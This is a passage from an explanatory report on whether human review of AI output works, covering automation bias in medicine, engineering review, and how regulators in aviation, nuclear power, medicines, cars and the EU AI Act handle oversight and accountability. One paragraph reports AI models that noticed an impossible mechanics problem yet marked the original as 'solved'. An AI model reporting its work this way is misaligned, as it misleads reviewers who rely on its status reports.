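The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the result held after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland had also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for nearly twice as many diagnostic examinations. Detection fell furthest at the centres with the highest initial rates, which could be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Even with the AI switched on, examinations found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the old rate without it. A change in patients or workload is therefore harder to dismiss, since either could have lowered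 both later rates, as could lost skill.

A later trial, also involving Yuichi Mori, did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after it was removed, not a significant change. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but showed no significant lasting gain or loss. An important difference between the trials is that the Norwegian doctors had no AI at all in the final phase, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days and may have come to rely on it. Neither trial establishes whether years of use erode skill.

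In engineering, the greater danger may be that young engineers never acquire the skill to catch errors. *Engineering judgement in the age of AI*, from Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers, argues that someone who has never checked a retaining wall design by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in an AI's version. Comparing engineers' skills before and after AI arrives could not measure this problem, because these engineers will never have worked without AI.

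### From hospitals to design offices

In a company survey of more than 400 engineering professionals and students, nearly nine in ten said they verify AI output before relying on it, according to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026). Most of the software engineers in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) rejected the idea of deploying AI-written code without review. These answers show that engineers intend to check, but not how many errors their checks find. The people overseeing AI agents in *Looks Fine to Me* also checked, but they still missed the hidden defect.

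Engineers have some advantages over radiologists. They can check a bending moment by recalculating it, which a radiologist can't do with a shadow on a scan. They can also compare a design with a written code, and they usually have hours rather than minutes. But a set of drawings contains thousands of values, and the dangerous error may be an omission. Feedback is also slow, since a footbridge with a missing load case can stand for years until a crowd and a high wind arrive together. The medical experiments therefore give good reason to expect automation bias in engineering, but we can't use their percentages to estimate how many errors a licensed engineer would miss.

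AI systems can make the reviewer's job harder by how they report their doubts. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 AI models mechanics problems, some of which described a physically impossible situation. In one, a beam rests on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The loads should lift the beam's left end, but the problem includes a gauge reading that shows it moving down. Three recent models failed to reject 12 of the 90 impossible problems put to them. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, answered a corrected problem and still marked the original as "solved". An engineer could catch this only by reading past the status line. Three other models rejected all 30 of their impossible problems, so this weakness may not last. Where it remains, office software that shows a green tick instead of the full reply would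 hide it.

### Fewer errors, weaker review

Review can become much less useful even as the work as a whole becomes safer. If an AI produces N outputs, a fraction e of them have a serious error, and reviewers catch a fraction c of those errors, then N × e × (1 − c) errors remain.

Suppose 2% of an AI's 10,000 outputs have a serious error and reviewers catch 80% of these errors. They catch 160 of the 200 errors and miss 40. Suppose the AI then improves until 0.2% of its outputs have a serious error, and reviewers, who now rarely see one, catch only 30%. They catch 6 of the 20 errors and miss 14.

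| | Earlier AI | Improved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in 10,000 outputs | 200 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 80% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 160 | 6 |
| Errors remaining | 40 | 14 |
| Reviews per error caught | about 63 | about 1,667 |

The public is safer, since 14 errors remain instead of 40, but almost all of the improvement comes from the AI. Without any review, the improved AI would leave 20 errors, half as many as the earlier AI left with review. If each review takes two hours, reviewers used to spend 125 hours per error caught and now spend more than 3,300.

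A smaller improvement could leave the public worse off. In the example, the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 20% to 70%, so the AI's error rate must fall by a factor of more than 3.5 to make up for the weaker review. If it only halved, to 1%, there would be 100 errors and reviewers would miss 70 of them, compared with 40 before. The danger may be greatest when an AI is accurate enough that reviewers relax but still makes errors they need to catch.

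Mistaken corrections also matter more as the AI improves. If reviewers introduce a serious error into 1 in every 1,000 correct outputs, they add about 10 errors in either case. Review then leaves about 150 fewer errors when reviewers catch 160, but about 4 more when they catch only 6. All of these rates are invented, and the fall from 80% to 30% is steeper than the one Wolfe and his colleagues measured. To know whether review reduces errors, a firm has to measure both the errors its reviewers catch and the errors they introduce.

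### Checking the AI with the AI

A busy reviewer may ask an AI to help with the check. One student in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, described turning to a second AI model under time pressure but said "it kept giving similar answers". Both models could have been right, or both could have made the same mistake, and the student had no way to tell.

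An engineer might check each of the earlier AI's outputs by putting it back into the same AI. If the AI repeated its mistakes 90% of the time, this check would expose 20 of the 200 errors and miss 180, which is far worse than the reviewer who caught 160. The engineer might still feel more confident, because every approved output had passed twice.

A different AI or a person can also make the same error. Yang and Wang found that wrong answers from the mid-scoring models mostly followed textbook shortcuts, which engineers learn too. In one problem, a thin curved strip, clamped at its ends, snaps through when a force pushes its midpoint. A common shortcut gives the critical force to within 0.3%, but its value for the bending moment at the clamps is off by 68%. An engineer who used the shortcut to check only the force would find close agreement and approve a dangerous answer.

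### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who works on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. They assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, he argues, but the evidence suggests that people cannot. Requiring oversight then legitimises flawed systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing to its human reviewer. It also lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the reviewer, though whether such blame is fair depends on how much control the reviewer had.

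He would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have a say before the agency could go ahead.

Green wrote about government decisions, and his argument applies only partly to engineering. An engineer can refuse to seal a design and redo the calculation, while a clerk may see little more than a risk score. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him describing human overseers as "on a tight schedule", with many cases to review, and this part of his argument better fits the engineer with two hours for a footbridge. Licensing boards already provide some institutional control, but an engineering licence isn't evidence that its holder can find an AI's errors. The strongest part of Green's case is his demand for evidence that human review works. A regulator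 who accepts it could keep human review but would have to stop assuming it is effective.

### Redesigning the review

The usual reply to Green is that poor results come from badly designed reviews, but some simple fixes do little. Spichak describes a hiring study in which stressing people's responsibility for the decision did not reduce automation bias. This should worry regulators who expect the threat of discipline to keep engineers alert. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that explanations from the AI don't reliably help either and can increase trust in a wrong answer.

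Reviewers could form their own view before they see the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether the order matters with 70 US physicians diagnosing written cases. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who saw it second scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps.

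This is weak evidence against judging first, because the AI alone scored 87%, so deferring to it usually helped. Judging first is supposed to help when the AI is wrong, and a trial with a mostly correct AI includes few such cases. The trial also found that the physicians' answers anchored the AI. When the AI received the physician's diagnoses before giving its own, its list included all three of them in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. An engineer who wants an independent opinion from an AI should leave their own answer out of the prompt.

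For the footbridge, the engineer could judge first by writing down the load cases before opening the AI's draft. This would take a small part of the two hours and help the engineer notice a missing load case, the kind of omission that is hardest to see in a finished document.

Independent calculation is a stronger check. Yang and Wang verified the answers to their own test problems by solving each one with two different methods, whose results had to agree to one part in a million. An engineer could likewise check the AI's model of the footbridge with a different method and separately chosen assumptions. This depends less on alertness than looking over a page does, but a full second calculation takes much of the time that the AI saved. Firms could reserve it for the values that matter most for safety.

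Warnings can direct reviewers' attention to likely errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians reviewed six AI recommendations, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which combined ratings from three AI models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, and a green light could make reviewers careless about an error that all three models share.

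Hiding the AI's least certain advice has a similar drawback. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding such advice reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led clinicians to miss more conditions that were present. An engineering firm that tried this would need to make sure its reviewers didn't treat the absence of a warning as an all-clear.

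The planted errors that *R-BED* proposes for measuring reviewers could also train them, because reviewers would see errors more often. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching for rare targets continued to miss fewer of them when given brief practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback. Several other attempts to reduce these misses had failed. However, Wolfe's result comes from picture searches, and a planted arithmetic slip won't prepare anyone for a missing load case. The firm would also have to remove every planted error before the drawings leave the office.

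The evidence for limiting workload is less direct. The pathology experiment suggests that hurrying makes experts' mistakes worse but not more frequent, and a firm can't use it to work out how many designs an engineer can review in a day. Planted errors could help set that limit too. If an engineer catches most of them in the first three reviews of the day and few in the sixth, the firm has good reason to limit reviews to three a day. A regulator who asks why two hours was enough to review a footbridge could expect to see figures like these.

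## When rules let the human step back, and who answers then

Figures on how many errors reviewers catch would also help a regulator decide when people can stop approving every output. Some regulators are already planning for that point by dividing the use of AI into stages, from systems that only advise to systems that act alone. They differ over what evidence justifies moving to the next stage and who is accountable once nobody approves the output.

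### Aviation

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels by the human's role. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. At Level 2, it takes decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, it operates with little or no real-time human intervention. A controller is "in the loop" if they have to act on Level 1 advice before anything happens, and "on the loop" if they oversee a Level 2 system.

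EASA has not finished the rules that would go with these levels. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal prepares the industry for Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. So far, Level 3 is covered only in a concept paper. EASA (2026) released the paper's third issue for comment in June, and it explores operations in which the human is remote or absent. A manufacturer aiming for Level 3 therefore has some guidance but cannot yet work to a finished set of European AI rules.

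EASA expects more evidence when the risk is higher and when people rely more on the AI. An applicant would have to define the system's purpose and where it may operate, show that it works in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and plan how to detect any decline in performance after deployment.

EASA also proposes a rule for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may not need formal qualification, meaning proof that it is reliable enough for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without that check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk. Two hours spent reading an AI's footbridge calculations would not count as full, independent verification, though a separate second calculation might.

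EASA leaves open who is responsible at Level 3. It advises authorities to ask each applicant who remains responsible under advanced automation and whether the human's expected role is realistic. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out a different scale in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027. At Level 0, a plant uses no AI. At Level 1, AI offers insight that doesn't affect safety or control. At Level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At Level 3, it makes decisions and operates under human oversight, and at Level 4, it operates without it.

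The level numbers don't mean the same thing in both industries. At Level 2 in a US nuclear plant, a person acts on the AI's advice, while at Level 2 in European aviation, the AI acts under supervision.

The NRC calls its levels "notional", and the plan is not legally binding. It suggests that higher levels may need closer scrutiny but sets no test for moving between them. A later assessment, which the NRC published in October 2024, found the agency's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that might need clarification.

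Nuclear regulation has changed more through rules about reactors than through rules about AI. A new licensing framework, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* notes that it is optional for companies. The framework divides plants into two classes, which eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, plants in one class, "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to control an accident. These plants can employ operators who hold a general licence under the regulation instead of operators whom the NRC licenses individually.

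The evidence that lets the human step back is therefore about the plant. If a reactor would shut down and cool itself whatever anyone did, the operator's alertness and the accuracy of any AI advising the operator matter much less. This avoids much of the difficulty of proving statistically that an AI rarely makes dangerous errors. It also fits long-standing practice, since reactor protection systems already act automatically when a reading passes a set limit. The NRC distinguishes such automation, which follows rules engineers wrote in advance, from autonomy, in which a trained algorithm determines both when to act and what to do.

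A self-reliant plant's design can make human action unnecessary for controlling an accident, but the regulation still requires people to be responsible for running the plant. Its text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires operators to be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are working. The plant must have enough operators to monitor fuelled reactors continually and to maintain "continuity of responsibility" at all times. All plants under Part 53 must also explain how operators can get engineering help when their procedures and training don't cover a situation. The person who provides that help must know the plant and hold either a relevant degree or a Professional Engineer's licence.

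The NRC may loosen this further for very small reactors. In May 2026, its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposed another framework, Part 57. According to an NRC summary, applicants could include features for off-site or autonomous operation. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet. If that fleet had twenty reactors, the operator would be answerable for all of them but might notice little about any of them, so this arrangement would be safe only if the reactors really can run without supervision.

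### Medicines manufacture

European inspectors have drafted rules for AI in medicines factories that treat human approval quite differently from how engineering regulators treat it. *Annex 22*, from PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates, covers AI in "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. In these uses, it allows only models that don't learn while in service and always give the same output for the same input, which excludes generative AI, including large language models.

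Draft Annex 22 doesn't allow generative models in critical work, even if a qualified person approves their output. It allows them in other work, where trained staff must make sure that the outputs are suitable. This restriction evidently reflects doubt that a human reviewer could make a generative model safe enough for critical work. By contrast, a rule that relies on an engineer's seal can let any tool draft a bridge, however critical, as long as the engineer takes responsibility.

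For the models it does allow, the draft lets a company do less testing if a person makes the final decision. In exchange, the company must describe the person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any other manual task. In the most critical cases, this may mean reviewing or testing every output. The company has to prove that the process works, including the reviewer's part in it, which is close to what Green demanded of governments.

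In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case in which reviewing every output failed. A client's AI tool classified deviations, which are departures from approved manufacturing procedures, by risk. Quality staff approved each classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results, it found that one site's deviations always came out as medium or low, though some should have been high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it scored an event as less serious when words such as "sterile" were missing.

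That pattern would have been hard to spot in any single report, however carefully someone checked it. The company has since required a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site where it has not been trained. An engineering firm could have the same problem if its AI learned from road bridges and then designed footbridges, where crowds matter more than lorries. The firm would need engineers to approve each job and someone to compare the load cases across many finished jobs.

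To replace a manual process altogether, a model must perform at least as well as that process did, so the company has to know how well its staff performed. An overall average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose staff classify 92% of deviations correctly, while the AI gets 98% of 900 deviations right at the sterile site but only half of 100 right at the packaging site. The AI's overall score of 93.2% looks like an improvement. The draft therefore has companies divide their data into relevant subgroups and allows different acceptance criteria for each.

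The manufacturer has to review the documentation of a model's training and testing, even if it bought the model from a specialist supplier. A named person also still has to certify batches of medicine, whatever the AI does earlier in the process.

Annex 22 is not yet final, and Bhandari confirmed on November 4 that it was still a draft. The public consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give early 2027 as the publication date.

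The exclusion of generative AI may not last. After some respondents asked for a way to use it, the agency held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) includes questions about how well guardrails can catch fabricated data and how much human approval is still necessary once they are in place. The agency also asked whether any critical decisions would remain off limits under every combination of guardrails and oversight. If so, AI will not be allowed to contribute to those decisions at all, and human approval will not be a step toward autonomy for them.

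### Eye screening without a doctor's reading

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to give a screening result for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the image. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from high blood sugar, and it can eventually cause blindness. A member of staff at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months.

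Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. An independent centre graded more detailed images of the same patients' eyes, and these grades served as the correct answers. The FDA reported that the system correctly identified 87.4% of patients who had more than mild disease and 89.5% of those who did not. Both figures exceeded the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

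A trial of this size could justify autonomy because the disease is common among the people screened. Nearly 200 participants had it, enough to estimate how often the system missed it. However, a dangerous design error that occurs once in 10,000 jobs would probably not appear in a trial of 900 jobs.

The system missed about one in eight patients who had the disease, but the FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor each year. Suppose 100 people in a town have the disease, and half of them see a doctor who never misses it. The doctor finds 50 cases, while the AI would find about 87 if it screened all 100 people at their regular clinics. If all 100 already saw the doctor every year, the AI would find fewer cases than the doctor.

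A specialist examines the patients the system refers and is likely to catch false alarms. Nobody needs to look at the images of patients it clears, so those patients depend entirely on the software until their next screening.

The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has accepted liability for its system's errors and carries medical malpractice insurance. Abràmoff, who founded the company, Tobey and Char argued in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020) that developers of autonomous systems should do the same when clinicians use those systems properly and for their approved purpose. The American Medical Association has adopted a similar policy, reasoning that developers are best placed to manage the risk of a system failing.

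This liability came from the company's own undertaking, not from the FDA's authorisation, and another developer could offer different terms. The clinic would still have to answer for its own mistakes, such as screening a patient for whom the system was not approved or failing to pass on a referral.

### Cars and the user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 writes the transfer of responsibility into law. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. Official safety principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

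The Act uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in such a car and could take the controls. While the car drives itself, this person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, the user has committed no offence. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the car's manufacturer or the company that developed the software. It must be of good repute, have enough money to meet its obligations and keep the car up to the standard for authorisation. Regulators can fine it or withdraw the authorisation, and it commits a crime if it withholds safety information from them or gives them false safety information. A licensed operator also has duties on journeys with no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxi rides. People injured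 by a self-driving car can claim from its insurer under an earlier Act, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

A car can end the user's immunity by issuing a "transition demand", which tells the user to take over within a set time. When that time runs out, the user is legally the driver again, even if conditions are getting worse and they have not looked at the road for an hour. Other systems that return control to a person could create a similar problem. If an AI design tool handed only its hardest cases to an engineer, the engineer would be responsible for the most difficult work with little recent practice.

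The safety driver charged after the Uber crash in Arizona would probably not have qualified for this immunity, because her job was to watch the road and intervene. The Act protects people whom the car has relieved of that job, but does little for a person on the loop who is still supposed to pay attention.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it is not yet in operation. In June 2025 the government announced that it would implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, private motorists in Britain cannot yet rely on the immunity.

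### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act instead lets a high-risk system act by itself, but a person must always be able to oversee it. The two main articles on oversight divide the work between the company that supplies the system and the one that uses it.

Article 14 requires the supplier, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires that the system help overseers remain aware of it, though the evidence from trained physicians suggests that awareness alone offers limited protection.

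Article 14 requires prior human approval only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In other cases, the provider must match the oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. A person can meet one of these requirements but not another. A graduate engineer might have been trained on the software but lack the competence to notice a missing load case. A senior engineer might notice it but have no authority to delay a project that a director has promised to a client. McClune writes that some companies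 have brought back senior staff they had let go, as contractors who supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors may know the work better than anyone else at the company, but the company may not renew their contracts if they keep stopping the system.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Providers and deployers that breach these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The Act sets no such fine for the individual overseer, but an employer or professional body could take action against them.

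Neither article is binding yet. Both were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. In aviation, EASA instead writes the Act's requirements into its own rules.

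An AI tool that drafts footbridge designs would probably fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's entry on infrastructure covers safety components used in managing and operating systems such as road traffic and electricity supply, and drafting designs is neither managing nor operating them. A European engineer who reviews AI-drafted drawings would then have to rely on national building law and professional rules, because Articles 14 and 26 would offer little help.

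### Whether accountability follows the approval

In eye screening and self-driving cars, accountability seems to move to the developer or operator when human approval is no longer required. The other sectors fit this pattern less well.

| Sector | Evidence before the human steps back | Who answers afterwards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening (US) | Trial against expert graders, with targets set in advance | Developer, for the system's errors | In use since 2018 |
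| Cars (Britain) | Safety of a careful and competent driver | Authorised entity, and the operator if there is no user-in-charge | Act passed, full start planned for late 2027 |
| Nuclear power (US) | Plant design that needs no human action to control an accident | Plant's licence holder and the operators on duty | Part 53 in force, Part 57 proposed in May 2026 |
| Medicines (EU) | Performance no worse than the process replaced | Manufacturer | Draft |
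| Aviation (EU) | Assurance in proportion to risk and reliance | Undecided for Level 3 | Proposals |

In nuclear power and medicines, removing human approval hardly changes who is accountable. The company that holds the plant's licence or makes the medicine must answer for safety whether or not people approve every step. The bank manager in Kuala Lumpur is in a similar position. Accountability shifts most where the person who used to make the decision, such as a driver, bore much of it personally. Engineering is closer to driving because engineers take personal responsibility for the work they seal.

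Accountability also does not pass to someone else automatically when the human steps back. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. California had already passed a law letting police send a notice to the manufacturer instead, but it did not take effect until July 2026. Until then, nobody had taken over this part of the driver's accountability, although Waymo could still be sued over a crash.

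The developer may also take on less responsibility than the human gave up. A doctor who misses a disease can owe compensation and can lose the right to practise. Digital Diagnostics has agreed to cover compensation, but it has no medical licence for a board to revoke. The FDA can act against the product, which may protect more patients than disciplining one doctor would, but no individual has to explain the error to a professional body. Britain's Act comes closer to replacing both consequences, because a company can lose its authorisation as well as money.

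The EU's AI Act complicates this pattern because it puts duties and fines on the provider and the deployer while a person still oversees the system. A legislature can therefore make companies answerable without first removing the human, which gives the companies a reason to choose a competent overseer and allow enough time for the job.

If a legislature let contractors build from AI-drafted drawings that no engineer had sealed, it would have to choose one of these models. Digital Diagnostics can reasonably accept liability because it controls much of what affects the result. Its system is used with a specified camera, on a defined group of patients, to answer one question. The developer of a design tool doesn't visit the site, survey the ground or estimate how many people might crowd onto a footbridge. The engineering firm supplies that information, so it would be hard to make the developer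 answer for the whole design. The nuclear model seems to fit better. The firm would answer for every bridge it designs, and a named engineer would always be in charge but would no longer approve each drawing.

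## What it means for an engineer to be in responsible charge

Under US licensing rules, an engineer may seal a document only if they were in responsible charge of the work behind it. A named engineer who runs a firm's bridge work without approving each drawing cannot seal the drawings on that basis. The *Model Law* defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. That definition dates back at least to the 1980s, when engineers mostly supervised drafters and junior colleagues. Applying it to an AI requires working out what control and supervision consist of.

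### Three definitions

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a US membership body, sets a strict standard in its Position Statement No. 10-1778, *Responsible Charge*. The engineer must be actively engaged in the work "from conception to completion" and must personally make the engineering decisions or supervise the others who make them. Someone who reviews documents after they are prepared, without having taken part in developing the design, is not in responsible charge. The statement isn't law. NSPE had set it to expire in September 2022 but still publishes the same wording.

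California leaves more room for review. Under section 404.1 of the California Code of Regulations, *Responsible Charge*, the engineer either makes the engineering decisions or "reviews and approves" them before anyone implements them. These decisions include which alternatives to compare and which design standards, methods and materials to use. If somebody else recommends a design criterion, the engineer must decide whether it applies before adopting it.

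As a practical test, California also requires the engineer who signs to be able to answer questions from competent, licensed engineers in the same field, for example about the method of analysis or the economics of other solutions. The answers must show that the engineer made or approved the decisions and knew enough to do so, but the engineer doesn't have to win an argument. Section 404.1 expressly excludes financial liability from the meaning of responsible charge, so a court would decide separately whether the engineer was negligent.

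Paragraph (d) of *21 NCAC 56 .0701 Rules of Professional Conduct* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2023) requires an engineer who delegates work to have the authority to change or reject it, and to use that authority both as the work develops and at the end. The engineer must also know the job's scope and limitations, be able to answer questions about the decisions, and accept full responsibility. If anyone doubts the seal, the engineer must prove responsible charge with calculations, drawings and other records.

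| | NSPE | California | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involvement | From conception to completion | Making decisions, or approving them before implementation | Throughout the work's development |
| Power over the work | Direction and control of anyone else who makes decisions | Control of the decisions, including whether to follow others' advice | Authority to change, reject or approve drafts and final work |
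| Answering questions | Not mentioned | Required | Required |
| Burden of proof and records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Engineer must prove responsible charge and keep records |

An engineer who guides a design from the start, rejects a weak option and can explain the rest would satisfy all three definitions. The definitions give different results for an engineer who only reviews the design at the end. That engineer does not meet NSPE's definition, however good the review. In California, the result may depend on the meaning of "implementation", which section 404.1 does not define. If it means construction, an engineer could approve all of an AI's decisions in one sitting after the design is complete. If it includes carrying a decision through the rest of the design, the engineer has to approve each important decision as it arises.

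### Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on cases involving unnamed engineers, considered generative AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, had two jobs for a client. The first was a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site that A had been observing for more than a year. The second was to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. A had strong technical skills but was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review A's drafts had recently retired. A used AI for both jobs. The drafting software was new to the market, and A had never used it before.

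Engineer A checked the AI's report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching online for phrases the AI might have copied. After rewording a few passages, A sealed the report and sent it to the client as a draft, without mentioning AI. A gave the plans only a cursory review and made some adjustments to suit the site.

The client found the report satisfactory apart from minor edits, though it read as if two authors had written it. The plans were worse because their dimensions were misaligned and they left out key safety features that local regulations required. The client told A to revise them.

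The ethics board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. A was competent and had verified the text, but had put the client's private information into an open AI system without permission and had not documented the required technical citations.
2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. A acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans.
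3. A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

The board's reasoning on disclosure does not fit its conclusion. In the discussion, it writes that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the society's rule about giving credit. That makes sense if using AI is like using a colleague's design, which an engineer would have to acknowledge. In the conclusion, however, the board treats AI like other design software, such as a spreadsheet, which nobody credits, and asks engineers only to consider disclosing a significant role. Disclosure would also have let the client ask how A had checked plans drawn by an unfamiliar AI tool, a practical benefit unrelated to credit.

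The finding on the report is also hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition, which the board quotes when it discusses the plans. A reviewed both documents after the AI had drafted them. If later review could never amount to responsible charge, a careful check should not have been enough for the report either. Perhaps the difference is that for the report, A knew the site, supplied the information and refined the prompts, while the AI mainly supplied prose. In the plans, the AI chose layouts and technical specifications, which are engineering decisions. The board does not draw this distinction. Since A neither guided the plans closely nor checked them properly, the case leaves open whether a thorough check alone would have been enough.

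### What the board took from older technology

The board had considered computer-aided drafting and design, or CADD, in Case 90-6, NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*. One engineer sealed documents he had prepared with such a system, and another sealed documents that people under his direction had prepared with one. The board approved of both. It regarded plain computer drafting as an improvement on the drawing board, but worried that an engineer might use a CADD system as a "crutch", adopting a solution he had neither prepared nor fully understood because he had seen the system work well before.

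Case 90-6 also relaxed an earlier ruling, Case 86-2, in which NSPE's ethics board considered a chief engineer who sealed more projects than he could check because he trusted his staff. The board found this unethical and suggested that "direction and control" meant doing every task oneself. Many engineers objected that nobody in a large firm worked that way. The board then accepted that an engineer may seal plans prepared by others after checking them "in some detail". Case 24-2 infers from this that engineers may seal computer-assisted work if they keep direction and control of it.

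NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, was about competence. A chemical engineer answered an advertisement for a CD-ROM that was supposed to make designing a highway as easy as clicking a mouse. He then began offering to design facilities, though he had no experience of doing so. The board compared him to the customer of a diploma mill, "self-certifying" his own competence. It objected to using the technology in place of engineering judgement, not to the technology itself.

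Unlike the chemical engineer, Engineer A was qualified to do the work. The board nevertheless applied the same principle to A, who had relied on the tool's judgement instead of properly reviewing the plans. Engineer A could have fixed the problem by spending longer on the plans, but the chemical engineer, who was not qualified for highway work, could have spent a month on it without recognizing what was missing.

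### Whether prompting counts as involvement

In *Regulation in the AI Era*, Raybon (2025), who runs Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. She answers that AI may assist a licensed engineer but cannot take over the engineer's judgement or accountability. Engineers still have to work out how much they must do themselves.

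Being in responsible charge depends more on involvement in the engineering decisions than on drawing the plans. In Case 20-2, NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, a public agency's staff decided how to repair each section of some underground utility lines, and a consulting firm turned their decisions into drawings. The firm's engineer was qualified to design the repairs and had reviewed the drawings. The ethics board still said it would be unethical for that engineer to seal them, because the firm had made none of the engineering decisions and never received the data on the condition of the lines. An engineer who redrew an AI's entire design by hand could have the same problem if the AI had made the decisions and the engineer had no basis for judging them.

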